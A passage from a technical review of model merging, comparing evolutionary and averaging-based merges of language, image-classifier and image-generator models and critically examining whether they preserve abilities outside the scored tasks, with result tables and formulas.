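| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Shisa Gamma, LoRA | 20.8 | 66.4 |
| Shisa Gamma, full fine-tuning | 19.2 | 54.5 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| WizardMath, LoRA | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| WizardMath, full fine-tuning | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Abel, LoRA | 40.0 | 52.8 |
| Abel, full fine-tuning | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| DARE with TIES, default settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Evolved merge | 52.0 | 70.5 |
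| Evolved merge, normalised weights | 50.0 | 65.9 |

Full fine-tuning lowered the nine-task average by 12 to 19 points. LoRA lowered it much less, and on Shisa Gamma not at all. The evolved merge outperformed every fine-tuned model on both measures, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of gradients. The merge drew on three models that already had the relevant skills, whereas each fine-tuned model had to learn the missing skill from about a thousand examples. A fairer control would take the merge with default settings and fine-tune it on the same problems.

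The last two rows of the table compare merges of the same three parents from two searches. Akiba and colleagues ran the second search later, with normalised mixing weights. Its winning merge solved five fewer of the 250 maths problems, well within sampling error, but averaged 4.6 points lower across the nine tasks. A search that scores only maths would rate the two merges almost equally. Each result comes from a single search, so some of the gap may be chance.

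The original search gave the three parents similar mixing weights that added up to nearly 2. Each parent therefore contributed about two-thirds of its change from the base model, compared with one-third in an equal average. The drift argument predicts that the smaller weights should protect the base model's abilities better, but they also weaken the merged model's Japanese, which came largely from one parent and which most of these tasks measure.

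### How M2N2 chooses and combines models

In these searches, people still had to decide in advance which groups of weights would share a setting. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), also at Sakana AI, removed that step in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* with an algorithm called M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches).

M2N2 keeps an archive of models, which at the start contains the original parents. At each step it picks two models from the archive, A and B, and draws two random numbers: a mixing ratio w and a split point s, which is a position in the list of weights. The new model is:

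- before s: SLERP(θ_A, θ_B; w)
- from s onwards: SLERP(θ_A, θ_B; 1 − w)

With w = 0.2, for example, the weights before the split lie a fifth of the way along the arc from A to B, and the rest lie four-fifths of the way. The new model enters the archive if it does better than the worst model there. Later merges can combine models that are already merges, each with its own split, so the search can gradually build up complicated mixing patterns.

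Repeated merging tends to make the archive uniform, which leaves nothing useful to combine. M2N2 counters this by making the models compete for credit on each example. Write s(xⱼ | θ) for a model's score on example xⱼ, and zⱼ for the total score of all the archive's models on that example. The fitness of a model is:

fitness(θ) = Σⱼ cⱼ · s(xⱼ | θ) / (zⱼ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and cⱼ is the credit available for the example. For right-or-wrong questions, cⱼ is 1; for graded scores, it is the highest score any model in the archive achieves.

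Suppose that the archive holds three models and the fitness function uses four questions:

| Question | A | B | C | Credit for each correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 |
| Fitness | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

C has one correct answer and B has two, but their fitness is equal because only C can answer question 4.

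M2N2 picks the first model of each pair according to fitness. It picks the second by an attraction score, which rewards success where the first model does poorly:

attraction(A, B) = Σⱼ cⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · max(s(xⱼ | θ_B) − s(xⱼ | θ_A), 0)

In the example, B's attraction score for A is 0, because B gets nothing right that A gets wrong. C's score is 1, so M2N2 would pair A with C.

This scheme preserves variety only on the examples that M2N2 scores. If B were the only model that could answer questions in Thai, but all four questions were about English arithmetic, B would get no credit for its Thai. The user also ends up with a single model, which can lack skills that other models in the archive still have.

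### Tests on digits and on language models

Abrantes and colleagues first tested M2N2 on small networks that classify handwritten digits. When it started from random weights and added random mutations, M2N2 clearly beat the other merging methods and roughly matched CMA-ES, which adjusted the network's 19,210 weights directly and took about 15 times as long. They then merged a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 with one trained on 5 to 9, and the movable split point was crucial in this test. The scored examples covered all ten digits, so the experiment could not show whether merging preserves abilities it was not optimised for.

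The language experiment combined WizardMath-7B with AgentEvol-7B, a model trained to act as an agent in interactive environments. Both descend from Llama 2 7B. The fitness function used 1,319 problems from the GSM8K maths benchmark and 100 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each method could evaluate 1,000 candidates, and Abrantes and colleagues ran each three times. They then tested the results on separate problems and tasks:

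| Model | GSM8K | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| AgentEvol | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.34 | 85.75 | 63.04 |
| M2N2 without split point | 34.34 | 87.95 | 61.15 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.20 | 87.91 | 60.05 |
| CMA-ES, one ratio per layer | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |

M2N2 had the best average, but it kept 98% of the specialist's score on WebShop and only 54% on maths. Both skills were in the fitness function, but the search could select a model that had lost 34 points of maths because no other candidate it found had a better total. CMA-ES kept more of the maths score but lost over two-fifths of the WebShop score. Targeting a skill therefore does not guarantee that it survives when the search maximises a sum. Abrantes and colleagues did not test any untargeted language ability,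 such as general knowledge or conversation.

The choice of maths problems may also have skewed the search. They came from GSM8K's public training set, which Akiba and colleagues had avoided because open maths models had already trained on it, so it could not measure ability accurately. If WizardMath had seen these problems, candidate merges close to it could have scored well partly from memory. The test scores come from GSM8K's separate test set, so memorisation would affect which merge won rather than the reported loss.

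### An image generator selected on Japanese captions

The third experiment is the one in which M2N2 appeared to preserve an ability outside the fitness function. It merged four versions of the image generator SDXL:

- SDXL 1.0, the original model
- SDXL-DPO, tuned on human preferences
- Juggernaut-XL-v9, another fine-tuned version
- JSDXL, trained on Japanese prompts

The first three had trained mainly on English prompts.

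In an SDXL model, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a network called a U-Net uses them to turn random noise into a compressed image over many steps. A decoder then converts that image into pixels. Abrantes and colleagues merged only the U-Nets, treating the attention layers separately from the rest. They kept JSDXL's text encoder, because it handles Japanese better, and the original SDXL decoder.

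For the fitness function, they used 2,000 COCO photographs with Japanese captions. Each candidate generated an image from a caption, and its score was the similarity between that image and the real photograph according to CLIP, a model that represents images by their content. The search used no English captions. They tested the results on 10,000 other photographs, measuring CLIP similarity and FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

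| Model | FID | CLIP similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL 1.0 | 57.70 | 73.68 |
| SDXL-DPO | 48.54 | 74.13 |
| Juggernaut-XL-v9 | 35.56 | 75.80 |
| JSDXL | 18.20 | 83.97 |
| CMA-ES merge | 13.51 | 84.67 |
| M2N2 merge | 13.21 | 84.85 |

The M2N2 merge reduced FID by 27% relative to JSDXL, the best parent, while CLIP similarity rose by less than one point. It also slightly beat the CMA-ES merge on FID, although CMA-ES had optimised FID directly. If the three English-trained parents received the same Japanese captions, their weak scores reflect the captions' language as well as image quality.

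To test the models' English, Abrantes and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 100 Japanese captions. Each model generated one image from each Japanese caption and another from its English translation, and CLIP was used to measure the similarity between the two images. The merged model averaged 0.787, compared with 0.701 for JSDXL, 0.584 for Juggernaut, 0.577 for SDXL-DPO and 0.567 for SDXL 1.0. With standard errors of about 0.01, the gap between the merged model and JSDXL is too large to be sampling noise. Abrantes and colleagues describe the result as an "emergent bilingual ability" and conclude that merging resists the catastrophic forgetting typical of fine-tuning.

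### What the English result can establish

The experiment shows that a search scored only on Japanese captions can produce a model that still responds sensibly to English ones. The broader claim about forgetting goes well beyond this, partly because the merged model uses JSDXL's text encoder unchanged. Prompts reach the U-Net only through that encoder, and the U-Net then interprets its output. The merge could therefore have damaged the model's handling of English only in the U-Net.

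The choice of parents also favoured English. Three of the four U-Nets had trained mainly on English prompts, and the fourth descended from the same English-trained base, SDXL 1.0. Averaging should protect the base model's abilities best, and English was one of them. SDXL 1.0 was also one of the four parents. Its task vector is zero, so any weight the search gave it pulled the merge back towards the base. Calling the English ability emergent is misleading, because SDXL 1.0 already had it. A harder test would use an ability that only one parent has and that the fitness function ignores.

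Another problem with the similarity measure is that it compares a model's two images with each other and not with the caption. A model that produced the same image for every prompt would score a perfect 1. SDXL 1.0 scores lowest, at 0.567, because it handles Japanese badly, and that score is little indication of how well it handles English. Some of the merged model's advantage could come from style. Abrantes and colleagues note that its images look more like photographs, and two photographs may resemble each other more than two images in different styles. Comparing images from unrelated captions would show how much similarity comes from style alone.

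Abrantes and colleagues could easily have tested English directly with the same materials, by generating images from English captions with each model and using CLIP to compare them with the real photographs. SDXL 1.0, with its own text encoder, would be the natural reference for retention. They show sample images from English prompts that look good, but they do not report such a score. They also do not report the cross-language similarity of the CMA-ES merge, so it is unclear whether M2N2 has any advantage here over other merging methods.

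The experiment's main weakness is that it had no gradient-trained control. Nobody fine-tuned an SDXL model on the 2,000 Japanese captions and then tested its English, so the result cannot show that merging caused less forgetting than fine-tuning would have. JSDXL, which was trained on Japanese with gradients, is the nearest substitute, but its training data and aim were different. Akiba and colleagues' language experiment also has limits, but it is better evidence for that comparison.

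### Why avoiding gradients is not what protects abilities

Gradient-free optimisation can cause models to forget earlier abilities, although Abrantes and colleagues list the absence of forgetting among its benefits. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found significant forgetting in language models trained with evolution strategies, which make random changes to a model's weights and move towards the changes that score well. The updates were much less sparse and orders of magnitude larger than those of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients.

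A more plausible source of protection is the limited range of models that a merge can reach. An evolution strategy can move every weight in any direction, whereas Akiba and colleagues' search adjusted only six numbers, which controlled how much of each parent's changes to use. M2N2 can vary the mix along the network, but Abrantes and colleagues switched off random mutation for the language and image models, so each stretch of weights remained a combination of the parents' weights in that stretch. If the parents all have an ability, most such combinations may keep it. The digit networks that M2N2 evolved from random weights lacked this protection because mutation could change any weight.

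These searches needed examples to score candidates, but not the parent models' original training data. This is an advantage because developers often publish a model's weights without that data. For this reason, Akiba and colleagues could not train one model on all the parent models' data. A developer who wants the search to preserve ability in a second language still needs examples in that language.

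### Fitting the scored questions

A narrow fitness function can give misleading scores even for the skill it measures, because the winner may score well partly by happening to suit the particular questions, especially when there are few of them. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) scores each candidate on only 20 to 100 questions, so that the search can run on a single consumer graphics card, and estimates how the candidate would have done on the rest.

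The estimate uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It gives each model m a list of abilities γ_m and each question i a difficulty βᵢ and a list αᵢ of how much it draws on each ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ · γ_m + βᵢ))

Mencattini and colleagues measure the parents' abilities on the full dataset and assume that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of theirs, so the program needs to estimate only the weights from the small set. This assumption is questionable for studying lost capabilities because, with positive weights that add up to 1, it cannot represent a merge that has lost an ability all its parents had. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that interference can break the assumption, but defend it by saying they care only about merges that improve.

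They tested the method on Japanese maths. The last row of this table is Akiba and colleagues' model, for which the search time is an estimate on the same hardware:

| Questions per candidate | Candidates | Search time | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 175 | 10 hours | 0.34 |
| 30 | 175 | 10.5 hours | 0.38 |
| 50 | 175 | 12 hours | 0.38 |
| 100 | 175 | 21 hours | 0.42 |
| about 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 0.49 |

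The last row differs in the number of candidates as well as the number of questions, so the first four rows are a cleaner comparison. In those rows, the results improved as the question set grew.

Small question sets are risky because of sampling error. A model that answers 40% of all questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / n) on a random set of n, which is 0.11 for 20 questions and 0.05 for 100. If 175 candidates all have a true accuracy of 0.40 and their errors are independent, the best of them will appear to score about 0.70 on 20 questions and 0.53 on 100. Real candidates share parents and tend to succeed on the same questions, so the inflation is smaller, and the statistical estimate reduces it further. Song and Zheng report that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, can find competitive merges with far fewer evaluations. Scoring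 fewer candidates also reduces the inflation in the best score.

Mencattini and colleagues checked whether their search had only fitted the format of the prompts. They merged an Italian model with itself by the same procedure, and its score on Italian maths fell. They took this as strong evidence that the gains in their other merges came from real transfer of skill. But the test could hardly have detected fitting to the format, because merging a model with itself gives the search almost no way to do it. SLERP returns the same model whatever the settings, and DARE with TIES can only rescale the model's changes from its base or delete some of them.

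Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGM*, report scores on both the questions that guided the search and separate test questions, which allows a direct measurement. They merged ten experts built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that had only been pretrained, and ran a separate search for each of eight benchmarks. They usually used 200 questions to guide the search and 1,000 to test the result. These are the mean scores in per cent:

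| | Questions used in the search | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, eight benchmarks | 37.8 | 32.7 |
| Evolved merges, eight benchmarks | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Base model, MMLU-Pro only | 27.1 | 20.7 |
| Evolved merge, MMLU-Pro only | 42.9 | 22.4 |

The merges scored 7.7 points lower on the test questions than on the questions used in the search, mostly because the test questions were harder rather than because of overfitting. The base model, which no search had selected, also scored 5.1 points lower on them. The merges' gain over the base shrank from 11.8 points to 9.3, so about four-fifths of it remained on the test questions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge, the gain shrank from 15.8 points to 1.7. The search scores on this benchmark are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests that the search used only 70 of its questions.

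The same risk appears when a search evolves something other than weights. *DarwinX* (2026) evolves agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and manages its work. The score that guided the search rose from 0.505 to a perfect 1.000, but the final harness solved only 28 of 41 held-out tasks (68.3%). Four specialised variants solved between 24 and 27 tasks each, though not all the same ones. Keeping several variants helped because their weaknesses differed. M2N2's competition for credit is based on the same reasoning.

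### Abilities outside the score in newer merges

A merge can overfit the scored skill without overfitting individual questions, so it can do well on new maths problems and still have lost its ability in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues predicted that repeatedly merging models at the top of a public leaderboard would cause this kind of problem, producing models that overfit its benchmarks. They suggested that searching on a task outside the leaderboard might generalise better. Their own merges support this at 7 billion parameters, but the losses at 13 billion show that it doesn't always hold.

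Jiang and colleagues describe their eight benchmarks as "unseen" tasks. The term means only that the experts had not trained on them. All eight were in the fitness function, so for the evolved merge they were targets. An equal average of the same ten experts is more informative about untargeted abilities, because it involved no selection at all. It is also possible to compare it with a model trained jointly on the experts' data. These are test scores in per cent:

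| Test | Base model | Joint training | Equal average | Evolved on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 42.5 | 30.5 | 28.3 | 39.7 |
| AbstainQA (knowing when not to answer) | 10.1 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 58.1 | 48.4 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 15.5 | 18.8 | 39.7 | 24.8 |
| Mean of all eight | 32.7 | 30.0 | 32.9 | 35.5 |

Unlike joint training, the equal average maintained the base model's mean score, but only because its maths score was unusually high. On the other seven tests, it averaged 31.9, close to joint training's 31.6 and below the base model's 35.1. It lost a third of the base model's TruthfulQA score, more than joint training did, while its HellaSwag score hardly changed.

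The evolved merge lost only 2.8 points on TruthfulQA and improved on AbstainQA. It used the same experts as the equal average, so merging them does not have to cause the losses seen there. Including an ability in the fitness function probably helped to protect it. The evolved merge also went through several rounds, with the best merges becoming the parents of the next, and this may have contributed to the difference.

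A fitness function can also reward properties that are not skills. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) builds on M2N2 and adds a term that favours sparse models, with many weights at zero. In principle, a developer could instead add a penalty for changing the base model's answers on general prompts. That would protect abilities the developer has no benchmark for, but it would also discourage the merge from restoring anything the base lacks.

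The largest recent evolutionary merges come from the Korean company VIDRAFT. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, merged models of 4 to 35 billion parameters and selected them on reasoning benchmarks. Their main model combines Qwen3.5-27B with a version of it fine-tuned on reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.6. The search sets 14 numbers, which control such things as the mix in attention layers and in six blocks of the network. One of them, τ, decides how far to trust a separate diagnosis of which weights matter for reasoning:

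final ratio = τ · (ratio from the diagnosis) + (1 − τ) · (ratio from the search)

The search's final τ for the main model was 0.556. The program makes the diagnosis by comparing each parent's internal activity on reasoning prompts and ordinary conversation, and combining this with weight statistics.

Kim and colleagues report nine benchmarks for this model, including three that mainly test knowledge. Scores are in per cent:

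| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-27B | Reasoning parent | Simple average | Evolved merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science reasoning) | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 77.9 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 75.4 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions (factual knowledge) | 74.8 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual knowledge) | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

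The evolved merge kept 99% of the better parent's MMLU score and scored slightly higher on the other two knowledge tests. This is encouraging, but the parents were already very similar, so merging them put little knowledge at risk. The simple average did nearly as well, which suggests that the parents' similarity mattered more than the search. The gains are also small. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the merge led the better parent by between one and two. Kim and colleagues do not describe using separate questions to choose the merge and to report its reasoning scores, so selection may have inflated those scores. Their overall averages are also about a point lower than the individual results imply.

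Kim and colleagues also compared versions of the merge on CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture. With the search alone and no diagnosis, the model scored 84.4 on the reasoning test GPQA Diamond, below both parents, and 69.2 on CLIcK. The full method scored 86.9 and 75.3, so its gain over the search alone was more than twice as large on CLIcK as on GPQA Diamond. The method did partly target Korean, since the diagnosis prompts included 20 on Korean language and culture. The paper does not give the parents' CLIcK scores, so the full method may have improved on the parents or only lost less than the search alone.

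## Experiments on image classifiers and image generators

Some of the clearest evidence about abilities that a merge didn't target comes from image models, because researchers can easily test a classifier on many labelled datasets. Most of these tests use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest match. It can do this for classes that no fine-tuning covered, so a fall in its accuracy on those classes directly measures forgetting.

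### Mixing a fine-tuned classifier with its base

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet, then took a linear average of its weights and the base model's, with a mixing weight of α for the fine-tuned model. They called the method WiSE-FT. It is the simplest possible merge, since α only scales a single task vector. They tested the result on five other datasets that show ImageNet's classes in different ways. These are accuracies in per cent:

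| Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Merged, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of the same kind) | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures) | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that misled an older network) | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
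| Mean of the last five | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning lowered mean accuracy by 4.8 points, while the halfway merge scored 3.5 points above the base model. For every α from 0 to 1, accuracy on each dataset stayed on or above the straight line between the two models' accuracies. On each dataset, the merge was more accurate than both models at some value of α.

This is better than the drift argument predicts. Halving a task vector quarters its squared length, so the quadratic formula alone would give a loss of about 1.2 points, a quarter of the fine-tuned model's. The gain suggests that the base was not at a minimum for these tests. Training on ImageNet teaches the classes, which also helps with sketches of them, and at half strength this benefit outweighed the damage. The five datasets therefore test the target skill under unfamiliar conditions, not an unrelated skill.

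Wortsman and colleagues also found that a model's score on ImageNet, the target dataset, poorly predicted its scores on the other datasets. Models fine-tuned at two different learning rates differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the other datasets.

In *MERGETUNE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the smaller ViT-B/16. The merge averaged 60.6 across the five tests, compared with 58.4 for the base and 53.7 for the fine-tuned model, but nearly all of its gain over the base came from ImageNet-V2, the dataset most like ImageNet. On the other four, the merge averaged 57.5 and the base 57.6. The merge scored about 2.5 points below the base on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. For this smaller model, merging recovered most of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning but added little on datasets less like ImageNet.

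The merging rule also affected the score. TIES scored 60.3, about the same as the plain average, while DARE scored 53.4, slightly below the fine-tuned model. DARE preserves the expected change in the weights, so on average it does not move a single fine-tuned model back towards its base.

Wang and colleagues also applied TIES and DARE to four CLIP models fine-tuned on only a few examples per class, mostly by adjusting prompts or small added modules. Merging these models with the base lowered their mean accuracy on ten other datasets in all eight cases, by 0.1 to 4.3 points. Wang and colleagues did not report results for plain weight averaging in this comparison, so the losses may come from TIES and DARE rather than from merging itself.

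*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to language models, averaging early and late fine-tuning checkpoints to keep answers varied without losing accuracy on a single try.

### Patching a model without losing other classes

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues used the same kind of average on tasks that had little to do with ImageNet in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022). They chose nine tasks on which CLIP did badly, including traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each. They changed only the part of CLIP that processes images, so the models could still match images to any caption. After they averaged each copy with the base model, ViT-L/14 gained 15 to 60 points on the new tasks and lost less than one point on ImageNet.

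Ilharco and colleagues chose α to maximise average accuracy on the new task and ImageNet, so ImageNet was a target in this experiment. Accuracy also did not fall substantially on four untargeted datasets on which CLIP was already good: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Food101. The best values of α hardly changed when each of these datasets replaced ImageNet in choosing α.

One general test could therefore stand in for the others. But all five datasets contain photographs of everyday objects, animals or food. A search over a single number also has little scope to improve results on one dataset at the expense of another, much less than an evolutionary search that sets each layer separately.

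Patching sometimes improved classes that nobody had targeted. Ilharco and colleagues split each of the nine datasets into two halves with no classes in common and patched the model on one half. Accuracy on the other half rose every time, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. They then patched on one dataset and tested on a related one:

| Patched on | Tested on | Base (%) | Patched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.4 | 93.2 |
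| MNIST | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 67.7 | 70.8 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | EuroSAT (satellite images) | 60.2 | 70.4 |
| EuroSAT | RESISC45 | 71.0 | 69.7 |

The fall from EuroSAT to RESISC45 was the only one among eight such pairs. The gains probably come from what the models learned in fine-tuning. Because the comparison is with the base model, it does not show whether interpolation increased or reduced them.

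It is less clear that merging protects abilities better than gentler training would. Ilharco and colleagues reached the same trade-offs between old and new tasks by stopping training early, lowering the learning rate or penalising movement away from the base model. Interpolation was mainly more convenient, because one training run gave every trade-off. But in the WiSE-FT experiments, only methods that averaged weights reached the best combinations of accuracy on ImageNet and the five related datasets.

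### Merging many classifiers

Ilharco and colleagues also combined all nine tasks in one model, in three ways. Training on all the data together and then interpolating worked best, coming within 0.5 points of separate specialists for ViT-L/14. Learning the tasks in turn, with an interpolation after each, came close for large models. On ViT-B/32, this raised combined accuracy by 11 points, while training in the same sequence without interpolating lowered it by 4.6. Averaging nine separately trained specialists with the base model, which is closest to an ordinary merge, did worst but still improved on the base.

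With more parents, the choice of merging rule can decide how much general ability survives. Qiu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Merge*, merged 8, 14 and 20 specialists built on ViT-B/32, adding them one at a time. They measured general ability as mean accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, none of which was among the merged tasks:

| Model | 8 merged tasks | General ability | 20 merged tasks | General ability |
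|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.1 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| Separate specialists, mean | 90.4 | 42.5 | 89.8 | 44.4 |
| Sum of full task vectors | 62.0 | 23.5 | 34.2 | 10.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 67.5 | 44.5 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| TIES | 49.0 | 21.3 | 59.9 | 51.4 |
| NUFILT | 83.6 | 52.3 | 71.0 | 44.5 |
| SAFE-Merge | 83.0 | 56.7 | 73.5 | 54.9 |

NUFILT is an earlier method that filters out parts of each new task vector that would disturb previous tasks. With 20 tasks, it scored 11 points higher than task arithmetic on the merged tasks but 9.3 points lower on general ability. A developer who looked only at the merged tasks would have chosen NUFILT without seeing that it lost nearly a quarter of the base model's general accuracy.

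With 20 tasks, the sum of full task vectors did by far the worst, which fits the drift argument, but with eight tasks TIES scored even lower than the sum. The direction of the drift may matter as well as the amount. SAFE-Merge scores each change by how far it lies along the main directions of the base model's weights, and drops the changes that score highest. General accuracy stayed close to the base model's when Qiu and colleagues kept the lowest-scoring half of the changes, but fell sharply when they kept the highest-scoring half.

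Qiu and colleagues concluded that the score identifies the dangerous changes, but the score also rises with the size of a change. The two halves contained equal numbers of changes but probably different amounts of drift. A control with equal drift would show whether the direction of a change matters apart from its size. They also discuss what share of changes to keep in light of its effect on the general tests, so those tests were not entirely independent of the method's design.

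Merging can also preserve the loss of an ability. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) describes merging a CLIP model that had forgotten ships with one that had forgotten aeroplanes. The merged model failed on both classes, even though each parent still recognised the class the other had forgotten. It also did worse on most other classes, but improved on a few, such as frogs.

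### How Diffusion Soup averages image generators

Generators are harder to assess because a prompt has no single correct image. Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Soup*, made one of the first quantitative studies of merging them. They divided their training data into shards, fine-tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each, and averaged the copies. If the owner of shard i withdraws its data, the developer can subtract that shard's model, θᵢ, according to its mixing weight wᵢ and rescale the rest:

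θ_new = (θ_soup − wᵢθᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ)

The result is exactly the average the developer would have made without shard i. Nothing learned from that shard remains, although the base model may already have learned similar content.

The main experiment used nine shards of roughly a thousand images each, covering categories such as animals, food and vehicles. Biggs and colleagues used three automatic scores. TIFA uses a second model to answer questions about whether an image matches its prompt, Image Reward predicts human preferences, and CLIP score measures the similarity of image and prompt.

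| Model | TIFA | Image Reward | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 85.5 | 0.30 | 0.259 |
| Nine specialists, range | 85.0–86.0 | 0.28–0.42 | 0.256–0.260 |
| One model trained on all shards | 85.5 | 0.34 | 0.257 |
| Equal average | 86.2 | 0.45 | 0.260 |

The averaged model followed prompts at least as well as the base model and every specialist. The TIFA prompts came from COCO, a collection of ordinary scenes, so this result suggests that general prompt following survived, but not that the averaged model kept what each specialist had learned. For example, Biggs and colleagues did not compare it with the animal specialist on animal prompts.

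Their removal test has the same gap. Removing any one specialist lowered Image Reward from 0.45 to 0.44 at worst. They present this as a strength, since a developer can remove data without harming the model, but it could also mean that each specialist contributed little that Image Reward measures.

The comparison with joint training may also overstate the benefit of merging. In a second experiment with five shards of attractive photographs, the jointly trained model's Image Reward was 0.37, below that of every model trained on a single shard (0.43 to 0.54). The averaged model scored 0.59. Biggs and colleagues think averaging counteracts overfitting, but better-tuned joint training might have closed part of the gap.

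### What a geometric mean does to content from one shard

Biggs and colleagues derived a prediction of what an averaged generator produces. At each step from noise to image, a diffusion model's network estimates the direction in which the log probability of the image rises fastest, ∇log pᵢ(x), where pᵢ is the distribution of images in shard i. Under the first-order approximation, the averaged network's output is the average of the separate networks' outputs:

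(1/n) Σ ∇log pᵢ(x) = ∇log [p₁(x) · p₂(x) · … · pₙ(x)]^(1/n)

The bracketed expression, with its power of 1/n, is the geometric mean of the shards' distributions, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A model trained on all the shards would instead learn the arithmetic mean of those distributions. The result is approximate even if the networks are exactly linear, because adding noise to a geometric mean generally differs from taking the geometric mean of noisy distributions.

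The two means treat content from one shard very differently. Suppose that for some prompt, one model draws a particular cartoon character 10% of the time, while every other model draws it 0.01% of the time. If the models otherwise agree, the merged model's chance of drawing it is:

| | Two shards | Nine shards |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (averaged weights) | 0.33% | 0.02% |
| Arithmetic mean (joint training) | 5.0% | 1.1% |

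Joint training makes the character rarer in proportion to the number of shards, while averaging the weights almost eliminates it. Each model that assigns an image a very low probability sharply lowers that image's probability in the merged model. If every model generates the character 10% of the time, both means give 10%. The geometric mean therefore preserves what all the parents share, including most of what they inherited from the base model, and suppresses what only one of them learned.

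Biggs and colleagues use this loss to prevent memorisation. They split a set of Pokémon pictures in two and trained a model on each half. Both models reproduced some of their training pictures, while the average of the two models produced images in the same general style that were less similar to the originals. Averaging a model trained on the whole set with the animal specialist made the images even less similar. This is useful if the pictures are private or under copyright, but a user who wanted the merged model to draw a specific character would lose that ability.

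Styles should behave similarly. Suppose a single number describes style, with sketches clustered around 0 and cartoons around 1 in bell curves of equal width. Joint training produces some images near 0 and others near 1, whereas the geometric mean is a single cluster around 0.5. Biggs and colleagues saw something like this when they averaged a Pokémon model with a model of line drawings and got line-art cartoon characters, a style in neither dataset. They suggest the geometric mean as the explanation but leave testing it to future work. Their evidence is a set of example images, so it does not show how often the merged model could still produce either original style.

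### Lost subjects in merged adapters

Users of image generators more often merge LoRA adapters than whole models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that an adapter can learn a new subject, such as someone's dog, from about ten photographs or fewer. Users then combine it with adapters for other subjects or for an artistic style. *NP-LoRA* (2025) defines the aim of such a merge as preserving both subject and style. Subject and style are both targets of the merge, but each comes from only one parent, so they are a good test of the prediction above.

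*LILAC* (2026) reports that merging adapters for three subjects preserved the right kind of content but not the subjects' individual identities. Concept fidelity stayed high, at 0.81, while similarity to the particular subjects averaged 0.29, just below the 0.32 cutoff for counting an identity as preserved. The success rate was therefore zero, which exaggerates the loss because many images may have narrowly missed the cutoff.

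The loss was nonetheless hard to repair. It grew with the number of subjects merged, and neither larger adapters nor merge strengths from 0.25 to 2.0 helped. Training the adapters to change the weights in orthogonal directions worked no better than an ordinary merge. This counts against a simple version of the drift argument, in which orthogonal updates should not interfere with each other. In a separate comparison, applying the same adapters in different layers instead of merging them raised identity similarity from 0.36 to 0.50, so the adapters still held the information and the merge had obscured it.

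Other work on generating several subjects in one image uses object detectors to count how often all the subjects appear and how often they collapse into one another. *MORE* (2026) adds a check for collages, since a model might pass the detector test by pasting subjects side by side. All of these measures concern the subjects the user asked for, so they can't show whether the merge damaged the model's handling of other prompts.

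### Safety filtering in merged adapters

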